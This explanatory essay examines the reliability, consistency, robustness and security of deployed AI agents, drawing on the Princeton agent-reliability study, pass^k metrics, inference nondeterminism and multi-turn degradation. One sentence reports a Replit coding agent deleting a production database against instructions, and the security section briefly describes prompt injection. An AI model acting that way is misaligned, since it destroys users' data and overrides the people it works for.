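# Reliability, Consistency and Security in the Usefulness of Deployed AI Systems

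## What it means for a deployed AI system to be useful

The usefulness of a deployed AI system is the net value it gives its user in real conditions, after subtracting the effort of checking and correcting its work and the harm its failures cause. Part of that value comes from the system's capability, which developers usually report as an average success rate on test tasks. The rest depends on whether the system behaves consistently when a request is repeated or reworded, whether users can foresee where it will fail, how much damage its failures do, and how well it withstands attacks.

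An average success rate is a poor guide to how useful a deployed AI system is. Suppose two AI agents (language models that can take actions as well as write text) answer customer requests for an airline, and each handles 90% of them correctly. The first fails on all group bookings, which make up a tenth of the requests, and gets everything else right. The second fails on a tenth of the requests at random, and would fail on a different tenth if the same requests came in again.

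Two agents could each mishandle 100 of an airline's 1,000 daily requests and still differ in usefulness. If the first gets every group booking wrong and everything else right, the airline can send group bookings to staff and leave the other 900 requests to the agent unchecked. If the second agent's mistakes can't be predicted, the airline must either check all 1,000 requests or accept that 100 customers a day get a wrong refund or a wrong flight. Checking might still be quicker than doing the work by hand, so the second agent may be useful, but it can't work alone.

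Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast. If failures stay on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, engineers can debug them and put guardrails around them; if they move about between runs, engineers can do neither. How much this matters depends on the kind of use. In augmentation, a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with a coding assistant. In automation, the output is the final action. An agent that is right 90% of the time and unpredictably wrong otherwise may be a good assistant and still be unacceptable as an automatic system. (The first airline agent has its advantage only because somebody spotted the pattern, and because staff can recognise a group booking before the agent touches it. Real agents fall somewhere between the two.)

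### What a benchmark counts

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. By itself, it only produces text. To make an agent, engineers run the model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a database search, and other software runs the command and returns the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model stops without finishing it. Engineers call the surrounding software a scaffold or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats every test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

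A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each attempt. In a flight-booking task, the agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but a good grader checks the airline's database for the reservation. The average success rate is the share of attempts that pass. It is easy to compare across agents, but it omits much of what the airline needs to know, including whether the agent can complete the same task reliably. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest scores 50%, the same as an agent that passes every task half the time.

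Anthropic recommends two kinds of test for an agent. Early tests use hard tasks with a low expected pass rate, and they measure whether the agent can do the tasks at all. Once the agent passes most of them, the same tasks are used to check that it still does them reliably, with an expected pass rate close to 100%. Published scores mostly measure whether an agent can do a task at all.

### What changes in deployment

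A benchmark keeps nearly all conditions fixed, but in deployment they vary. Customers phrase the same request in many ways, the company behind the flight database renames a field, and the model's developer replaces the model with a newer version. The agent also has access to real money and records, so its mistakes can be expensive. Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Some of the people who write to the agent, or who write the web pages it reads, also want it to misbehave.

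The people who build these systems rank reliability as their biggest development problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. The teams mostly coped by limiting their agents' autonomy. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. Many teams started with their own employees as users, because errors did less harm there and someone was around to catch them. Some kept old models running alongside new ones because prompts and checks that worked with one model failed with its successor, so switching to a more capable model could make a working product worse.

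That survey leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks. It also ended in November 2025, and the field changes quickly, so the ten-step figure in particular may be out of date. Problems with new model versions seem to have persisted, though. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, covers February to May 2026. Its participants reported six challenges, which again included instability after model updates, as well as unreliable evaluation.

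### What older engineering fields do

Computer scientists began developing a shared vocabulary for this problem in 1980, long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the result. Its central term is dependability, which is a system's ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. An average success rate measures how often a system fails, but not how much harm its failures do.

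Dependability in this sense includes availability (the system is ready when people need it), reliability in a narrow sense (it goes on giving correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences), integrity (no improper alterations to the system) and maintainability (engineers can repair and modify it). Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures by whether they come with a warning and by how severe they are, from minor to catastrophic. The harm from a minor failure is about equal to the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude greater, so that no plausible number of successes makes up for it.

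The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, lowers the permitted failure rate by a factor of a hundred with each step up in severity. A minor failure may happen up to about once in a thousand flight hours. A major failure, which might injure somebody, may happen up to about once in 100,000 hours, and a hazardous one, which seriously or fatally injures a few people, up to about once in ten million. A catastrophic failure, normally with the loss of the aircraft, must be rarer than about once in a billion hours. In addition, no single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault.

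Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes a method based on what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Analysts estimate how often accidents would damage a reactor's core, then how often they would release radioactivity, and then the resulting injuries and contaminated land.

Classical reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. So far nobody can apply this definition directly to AI agents, which, as Rabanser and colleagues explain, meet none of its requirements. People disagree about what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right answer by an unsafe route. Nobody can list in advance the requests, web pages and tools an agent will meet, and its surroundings keep changing. Researchers can now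 measure behaviour that bears on the same concerns, but without the guarantee that an aircraft certificate carries.

### Reliability and security

Current work on agents now uses "reliability" as an umbrella term for four of these measurable properties. Consistency, which the second airline agent lacks, is whether repeated runs of the same task under the same conditions give the same result. It isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Robustness is whether the system still succeeds after harmless changes in wording, tools, surroundings or model version, such as when a customer writes "Friday a.m." where the test had "Friday morning".

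Predictability is whether the system or its user can tell in advance, or from the system's stated confidence, when it will fail. An agent that is often wrong but flags the doubtful cases can be more useful than one that is rarely wrong but never signals doubt. Severity is how much harm a failure does. Misfiling a document and deleting it each count as one failed task, but deleting it usually does more harm. Some papers, including the Princeton one, use "safety" to mean limiting severity, a much narrower meaning than the word has elsewhere in writing about AI.

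All four concern natural variation and accidents. Security is a system's ability to keep to its user's intentions and protect their data when someone is trying to make it fail. In a prompt injection attack, for example, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

An accident and an attack can look the same. Suppose an agent sends a customer's file to the wrong address. It may have confused two similar names, or it may have just read an email with a hidden instruction to send the file there. The two differ in how often the error will happen again. If an accident affects one request in 100,000, the airline can estimate the damage and accept it, but an attacker who finds that one request can send it every minute. The first airline agent has the great advantage that its weakness is easy to foresee, but even this becomes a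 liability if an attacker learns of the weakness before the airline fixes it.

The two problems share some causes. Avižienis and colleagues classify human-made faults by whether someone intended harm, but they add that an external fault of either kind usually does damage only if the system already has an internal weakness. So a repair for one problem sometimes helps with the other. Measurements carry over less easily, because ordinary users in a test aren't searching for the worst possible input.

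### The Princeton study

Much of the evidence on the four reliability properties comes from the study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from the first, GAIA, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically get more than 90% of such questions right. The second was τ-bench, in which the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and passes only if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

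They ran every task five times, with the setting that controls deliberate randomness at zero where possible. They also tried five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They had another model, GPT-4o, check the records for broken rules and grade the harm.

This produced twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Four measure consistency, three robustness, three predictability and two severity. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes severity because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still score well on average.

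The main finding is that models became much more accurate over two years of releases but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where the Princeton group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable than the models they replaced. Consistency was among the aspects of reliability that improved more slowly.

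How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy depends on the scale, however. On the tracker's leaderboard, the least reliable model scores 0.69 for reliability and 16.7% for accuracy, while the most reliable scores 0.87 and 74.6%. Accuracy more than quadruples between the two models, while reliability rises by about a quarter. But the reliability scale starts high because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so a model can fail five tasks in six and still score 0.69. Accuracy's lead is smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score, with the shortfall shrinking by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability.

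Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their two benchmarks cover only a small share of the tasks agents do, and they used one agent design on each, so a different scaffold might give a different profile. The severity scores come from an AI judge that has its own reliability problems. Setting randomness to zero may make the models look better than they are, since some work best with a little randomness. They also tested no attacks, so their results don't cover security.

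The tests are also small. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, an agent could complete all of them without a serious accident and still have one about every 43 runs. A test of that size can't establish a failure rate of one in a million, let alone aviation's one in a billion.

Figures that predate two corrections are still in circulation. An earlier preprint scored outcome consistency incorrectly, giving zero to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. The group also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers during the test, in some cases by visiting websites that host them. The final version, in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, corrects the formula and closes the leaks the group found.

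The Princeton group treat reliability as separate from capability, but this is open to dispute because, as they concede, a model that got every task right would also be perfectly consistent. One question is therefore whether these properties are part of capability and will come as models improve. Another is how badly failures affect users, since a system that succeeds on 90% of 1,000 tasks could lose 100 bookings or misspell 100 names. A third is how experience with deployed models changes what developers treat as a safety priority, since they learn about many of these failures only after release.

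## Consistency across repeated runs

To measure consistency, researchers give an agent the same task several times and count how often it succeeds. They summarise the counts as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. A wide gap between them means that the agent often solves a task on one run and fails it on the next.

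pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five versions of a program, run them all through a set of tests and keep one that passes. pass^k is closer to what an airline needs, because each customer normally gets one attempt and every attempt counts.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each average 60% on the same ten tasks. Agent A solves the same six tasks on every run and always fails the other four, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run.

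| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99.0% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 7.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Repeating a task doesn't change agent A's result. Agent B succeeds on each run with probability 0.6, so over five runs it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of succeeding at least once and a 7.8% chance (0.6⁵) of succeeding every time.

Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, the measure in the last row. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks, so an agent that succeeded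 90% of the time on every task would score only 0.64.

Nobody can observe p directly, though, and estimating consistency from a few runs tends to overstate it. With K runs, the expected score on a task is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. For agent B, that is about 0.23 with five runs and 0.36 with three, against a true value of 0.04. This happens because a few runs of an erratic agent often split more unevenly between success and failure than its true success rate would suggest. Agent A's score stays at 1 however few runs there are, so small samples make the two agents look more alike than they are. The Princeton group know about the effect, and explain in their tracker that they chose to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate what a larger number would show.

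### pass^k on τ-bench and since

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service test that the Princeton group later used. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a newer test of agents under repeated runs and faults, reports that agents that succeeded on 60% of single attempts at τ-bench could be consistent only 25% of the time over repeated trials. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 38% on four attempts out of four. An agent like A would have stayed at 60%, and an agent like B would have dropped to 13%. GPT-4o was in between because it solved some tasks reliably and others only on some runs.

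Toloka, a company that supplies data to AI developers, reports more recent results in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. It ran 18 models on routine business tasks in seven fields. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass^5, at 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%. Toloka has never published the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them.

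The 52% score is discouraging for anyone who wants to automate such work, but it doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.5 is inconsistent. An agent would get the same score if it always solved 52% of the tasks and never solved the rest, or if it had about an 88% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Telling these cases apart also requires the single-attempt success rate.

### Why runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts these scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), so lowering T makes the top-scoring token more likely to be drawn.

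Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the case of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. (A real model would spell out each move in several tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) The probabilities come out as follows:

| Temperature | Look up order | Pass to a human | Ask a question | Refuse |
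|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 26% | 21% | 8% |

At temperature 1, more than a third of runs do not begin by looking up the order, even though the model, the request and the scores are identical each time.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on its starting value, or seed. An engineer who fixes the seed and everything else can repeat a run exactly. A simpler method is to set the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the top-scoring token at each step. This can make the writing repetitive, and users can't always change the temperature. The reasoning models in the Princeton tests, which write out their working before they answer, offered no temperature setting, so Rabanser and colleagues left them on their providers' defaults. Those models'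 scores may therefore reflect ordinary sampling as well as the subtler effects that remain at temperature zero.

### Variation at temperature zero

The subtler effects begin with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. Horace He also shuffled and added the same eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

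Rounding alone can't explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order always give the same total, so something must change the order. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Horace He argues that this doesn't cause the variation when a model generates text, contrary to a common theory. When he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result matched to the last bit.

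He says the order depends on other people's requests. A server handles many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and GPU routines divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs again, but a single user cannot control that set. *Vosti* (2026) points to further causes in the software that runs the server, which may cut a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored calculations. Engineers who want identical outputs therefore have to control that software as well as the GPU routines.

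These rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

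He and his colleagues then rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal routines, 55 with the new ones, and 42 after they improved one of them. That is still about 60% longer than normal, though they had put little effort into optimisation.

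Later work has reduced the slowdown, at least in some settings. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, cut the overhead to about 34%. But requests in a batch share the same routines, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing the parts that fail, so that the extra work falls mostly on the requests that need repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled shapes, and processed 15% to 324% more text in a given time than the rewritten routines. In early 2026 *LLM-42* still described repeatable output as largely confined to debugging and verification, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary commercial service may not get identical answers even at temperature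 zero.

Making agent B's outputs perfectly repeatable would be only a partial fix, even if it were free. Agent B would then fail on the same tasks every time, as agent A does. Its failures would be easier to debug, but there is no reason to expect fewer of them. Its outputs would also be repeatable only for identical inputs, which customers rarely supply.

### How small differences grow

"Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, so the difference hardly matters in a chat. But an agent's text becomes an action, and Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops that can magnify a difference. In the inner loop, the model computes each new token from the text so far, so changing one token shifts all the scores that follow. In the outer loop, the agent issues commands and reads the results, so a changed command can return a different result for the model to read next.

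In one of their examples, an agent queries a database for customers whose status is "active" on one run, and for those whose status is "active" or "pending" on another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but the second can return a longer list, and the agent plans its next step from the list it gets. Even perfectly repeatable software would not make the runs match again after this, because they would be working from different information.

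The more steps a task has, the more chances there are for runs to diverge. If each step had a 1% chance of diverging, about 40% of 50-step runs would diverge at least once. Many of these differences are harmless, since there is usually more than one way to complete a task such as finding a flight. Some would occur even if the model were deterministic, because a web page can change between runs or a database can take too long to respond. On τ-bench, another language model plays the customer, and its replies can also vary, so part of the inconsistency measured there may come from the test rather than the agent.

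### What the Princeton runs found

Two runs can end with the same correct booking but differ in the actions taken and the resources used. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure two more kinds of consistency. Trajectory consistency has one score for whether an agent uses the same kinds of action in similar proportions, and another for whether it takes them in the same order. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, both scores compare only successful runs because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. Resource consistency is whether the cost, time and number of steps stay about the same.

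Outcome consistency reportedly remains low even in recent models. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives consistency scores of 0.829 for outcomes, 0.883 for kinds of action, 0.815 for the order of actions and 0.840 for resources.

The number of tasks with mixed results can be estimated from the outcome score. Although the paper describes five runs of each task, the published τ-bench figures fit three. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs of each task would make 130, and 103 successes would then give 79.2% and 104 would give 80.0%. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so a score of 0.829 corresponds to five tasks with mixed results out of 26. The same calculation fits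 the figures in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the latter for a small model from 2024.

| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Always passed | Mixed results | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

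If this reading is right, GPT-5.5 has a pass@3 of about 90% and a pass^3 of about 70%. An airline that judged the model by its 79.5% average would overestimate how many kinds of request it could hand over without checking. The three models' consistency scores are close together, and a gap of one or two tasks out of 26 could easily be chance. But the number of tasks the models always passed varied a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku is consistent mostly because it fails the same tasks every time, which doesn't help customers.

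GPT-5.5 is less consistent on GAIA, the test of web research and reasoning, than on τ-bench. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its overall consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Its average outcome score over both tests is 0.71, which implies a score of about 0.59 on GAIA and therefore mixed results on at least four questions in ten. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GAIA's open-endedness. An agent on the open web can take many more routes than one with a fixed set of airline tools.

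The best models now give the same result on most tasks, which somewhat qualifies the finding that recent models remain inconsistent. On the tracker, average outcome consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, and the four most accurate models have the four highest scores, all above 0.8. GPT-5.5 is not among them. High accuracy partly explains these scores, since an agent that passes nearly every task has few left on which its results can vary.

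All 15 models score 0.09 to 0.19 higher for choosing the same kinds of action across runs than for taking them in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a weakness in planning. That interpretation may be too strong, because sometimes the order doesn't matter. It does matter when one step is a safeguard for the next, as when an agent must confirm a caller's identity before opening the account. Varied sequences also make an agent's work harder to audit.

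Resource use also varies considerably between runs, particularly on GAIA. The resource score is based on each resource's standard deviation divided by its average. GPT-5.5's score on τ-bench corresponds to a typical spread of about 17% around the average, and its implied score on GAIA corresponds to about 50%. For most models, resource use also becomes less predictable as the questions get harder. Gemini and many Claude models take far more actions on hard questions than on easy ones. A company can't set a sensible price or time limit for a task from one trial run.

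Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton group suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a problem. This is plausible, but smaller models' outcomes are probably also consistent partly because they fail the same tasks every time. The least accurate model on the tracker has an outcome consistency score of 0.80, well above GPT-5.5's 0.71. Repeated failure can't explain trajectory consistency, which counts only successful runs, but weak models may succeed mostly on easy tasks with one obvious route.

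### When variety is useful

One objection to all these measures is that variety is sometimes useful, both in brainstorming and in searching for solutions. Given five attempts at each of the ten tasks, agent B has about a 90% chance of solving every task at least once, while agent A never solves more than six. Agent B is therefore the better choice when correct solutions are easy to recognise. Training may also need variety, because a model that always tries the same approach won't discover a better one.

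Rabanser and colleagues accept this. They reply that consistency is a property to measure, and that how much of it is desirable depends on the job. A coding agent in an automated build system, for example, should give the same output for the same input. For other jobs, users can raise the temperature, and can give the consistency scores less weight or leave them out. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also raise the possibility of agents that explore different strategies during development and follow a settled plan once deployed.

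The reply works for anyone who looks at the separate scores, but consistency makes up a third of the overall reliability score whatever the job. Within that third, an agent loses points for taking different steps to the same correct booking, such as reading the fare rules before opening the booking in one run and after opening it in another, which an airline may not mind. Outcome consistency matters more, because if the agent refunds one customer and refuses another with an identical ticket, the airline has to explain why.

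## Robustness to changes in wording, tools and model version

Robustness is how much of its success an agent keeps when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter, whereas consistency concerns repeating a task under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the agent's accuracy with the change by its accuracy without it. They cap the ratio at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better after the change.

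A ratio of 0.9 can mean that accuracy fell from 50% to 45% or from 90% to 81%. For an airline with 1,000 requests a day, failures would rise from 500 to 550 in the first case and from 100 to 190 in the second. The second agent is still much better, but an airline staffed for 100 failures a day would need almost twice as many people. Reports of the ratio should therefore include both accuracies.

The ratio also misses changes that cancel out. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks that it used to pass and pass five that it used to fail, the agent still scores 1. In short tests, the cap also biases scores slightly downward. A perfectly robust agent will sometimes do slightly better after the change and sometimes slightly worse, just by luck. Because the cap lowers the better results to 1 but leaves the worse ones unchanged, the agent's average score is a little below 1.

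### Rewording, faults and formats

For the wording test, the Princeton researchers had GPT-4o write five versions of each task as if typed in a hurry, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. On τ-bench, the simulated customer wrote this way throughout the conversation.

It is hard to guarantee that rewording a question keeps its meaning and difficulty the same. One sample question from Rabanser and colleagues asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify either. Other rewordings could lose a detail. The only filter they describe removes stray formatting and very short texts, so some of the measured sensitivity may come from flawed paraphrases rather than from the agent.

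In the fault test, software injected faults into a fifth of the agent's tool calls. Most were timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and lost connections. The format test changed how data looked but not what it meant. In the airline's records, for instance, "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the label "flight_number" became "flightNumber". The agent also had to use new names for some fields in its commands.

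Princeton's tracker gives scores for 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Change | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Agents at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Data formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 9 |
| Wording | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 2 |

The typical agent loses about an eighth of its successes when users reword their requests, and almost none when tools fail. The gap between the best and worst agents is about the same for all three changes, but most scores for tool failures are close to 1, while the wording scores are spread out. High accuracy does not guarantee robustness to wording. The agent with the best overall reliability score has an accuracy of 74.6% and a wording score of 0.84, which implies an accuracy of roughly 63% on reworded tasks.

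The Princeton researchers call it counterintuitive that agents cope with real technical failures but do worse when instructions are reworded. This is partly because their fault test is mild. In their published code, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before reporting a fault to the agent, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. With an initial fault rate of 20%, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls has about a one in five chance of encountering a fault.

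Most of these faults are also easy to notice. A timeout produces an error message, and the usual remedy is to try again. But if an agent misreads a question, every tool may work perfectly and nothing indicates the answer is wrong. Faults that return incomplete, garbled or empty data are the most like a misreading, and they reach the agent in only about one call in 500.

The effect of rewording also depends on the task. Most of the leading models lose little accuracy on reworded τ-bench requests, but several lose a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues again point to GAIA's open-endedness as the reason. Most phrasings of an airline request lead to the same few commands, but an agent that reads a research question slightly differently may start a different search and get further off course with each step. This seems plausible, and it means that a customer-service test may overstate the robustness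 of an agent intended for research. Rabanser and colleagues found no clear link between robustness and question difficulty.

An agent that scores highly for handling faults and format changes may still fail when an airline replaces its booking system. The main tests used only medium-strength format changes, although the researchers had also designed a severe setting that shortens "flight_number" to "flt_no" and replaces "basic_economy" with "Y". The tests also left out reorganised databases, new versions of outside services and redesigned documents, all of which agents encounter in practice.

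### Instructions spread over several turns

People often give an instruction in pieces because they don't know what the system needs or haven't yet decided what they want. To test how well models handle this, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents.

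In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one at a time in later messages. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which fact to reveal next. The models being tested were not warned that the first message was incomplete.

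Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in three forms: the original, the pieces spread over several turns, and the pieces in a single message as a bulleted list. The list was a control. Models kept 95% of their original performance on it, so splitting the instructions had lost little information. When the pieces arrived one by one, performance fell by an average of 39%. (The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which is only 28%. The larger figure averages the relative falls on the six tasks.)

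A fall of 39% is a robustness ratio of 0.61. The 15 models' ratios ranged only from 0.51 to 0.66, and strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost about as much as small ones. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, just two turns caused the problem.

The loss has two parts, lower aptitude and greater unreliability. Aptitude is a model's score on its best runs of an instruction, at the 90th percentile. Unreliability is the gap between that score and its score on its worst runs, at the 10th percentile. On pass-or-fail tasks, this gap resembles the one between pass@k and pass^k. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, about 50 points separated the best and worst runs of the same instruction.

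Under these definitions, most of a loss spread evenly across instructions counts as unreliability. If a model's chance of solving each instruction drops from 95% to 60%, it will still almost always succeed at least twice in ten runs, so its aptitude hardly changes and nearly all of the loss counts as unreliability. But the result does rule out the explanation that conversation made certain tasks impossible, because the models could usually still solve them, though on fewer runs.

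Setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut its unreliability on the original instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation, about 30 points remained, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero.

Laban and Hayashi examined the conversations and found that models tended to answer too soon and guess the missing details. The models then built on their wrong answers instead of starting again, and gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which may be why the two reasoning models, whose replies were a third longer on average, did no better than the others.

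Repeating the facts helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the original instructions and 59.1% in conversation. Its score rose to 65.3% when each message repeated all the earlier ones, and to 76.6% when a final message restated everything. The results for the bulleted list suggest that starting a new conversation with all the facts in the first message would work better.

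Laban and Hayashi expect larger losses in real use, because the simulated user always supplied enough information in the end and the test stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer. However, the simulated user went on to the next fact after a wrong answer. A real user who noticed the error would often point it out, which could make the losses smaller.

Newer models do slightly better. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average fall had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the comparison as one with the bulleted list, and the older models fell only about 36% against that baseline. Developers have released several generations of models since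 then.

Training can close much more of the gap. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train a model to wait to answer while information is missing, then answer as it would have if it had received everything at once. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions. The correct final answers came from the model's own behaviour on complete instructions, so much of the original loss was due to conversational habits.

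### Changes behind an unchanged name

A company that rents a model normally reaches it through an API, a connection that lets its software send requests to the developer's servers. When the developer updates the model, the company's agent can behave differently even if the company hasn't changed its own prompts or code. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on some tasks. In one test, the June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, so programs that tried to run the output directly would fail.

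An AI system's answers can get worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reported that Claude's answers had got worse for some users in August and early September because the company had introduced three separate bugs into the systems that run its models.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with room for a million tokens of text. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed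 nothing. Misrouting was far rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google, affecting at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's.

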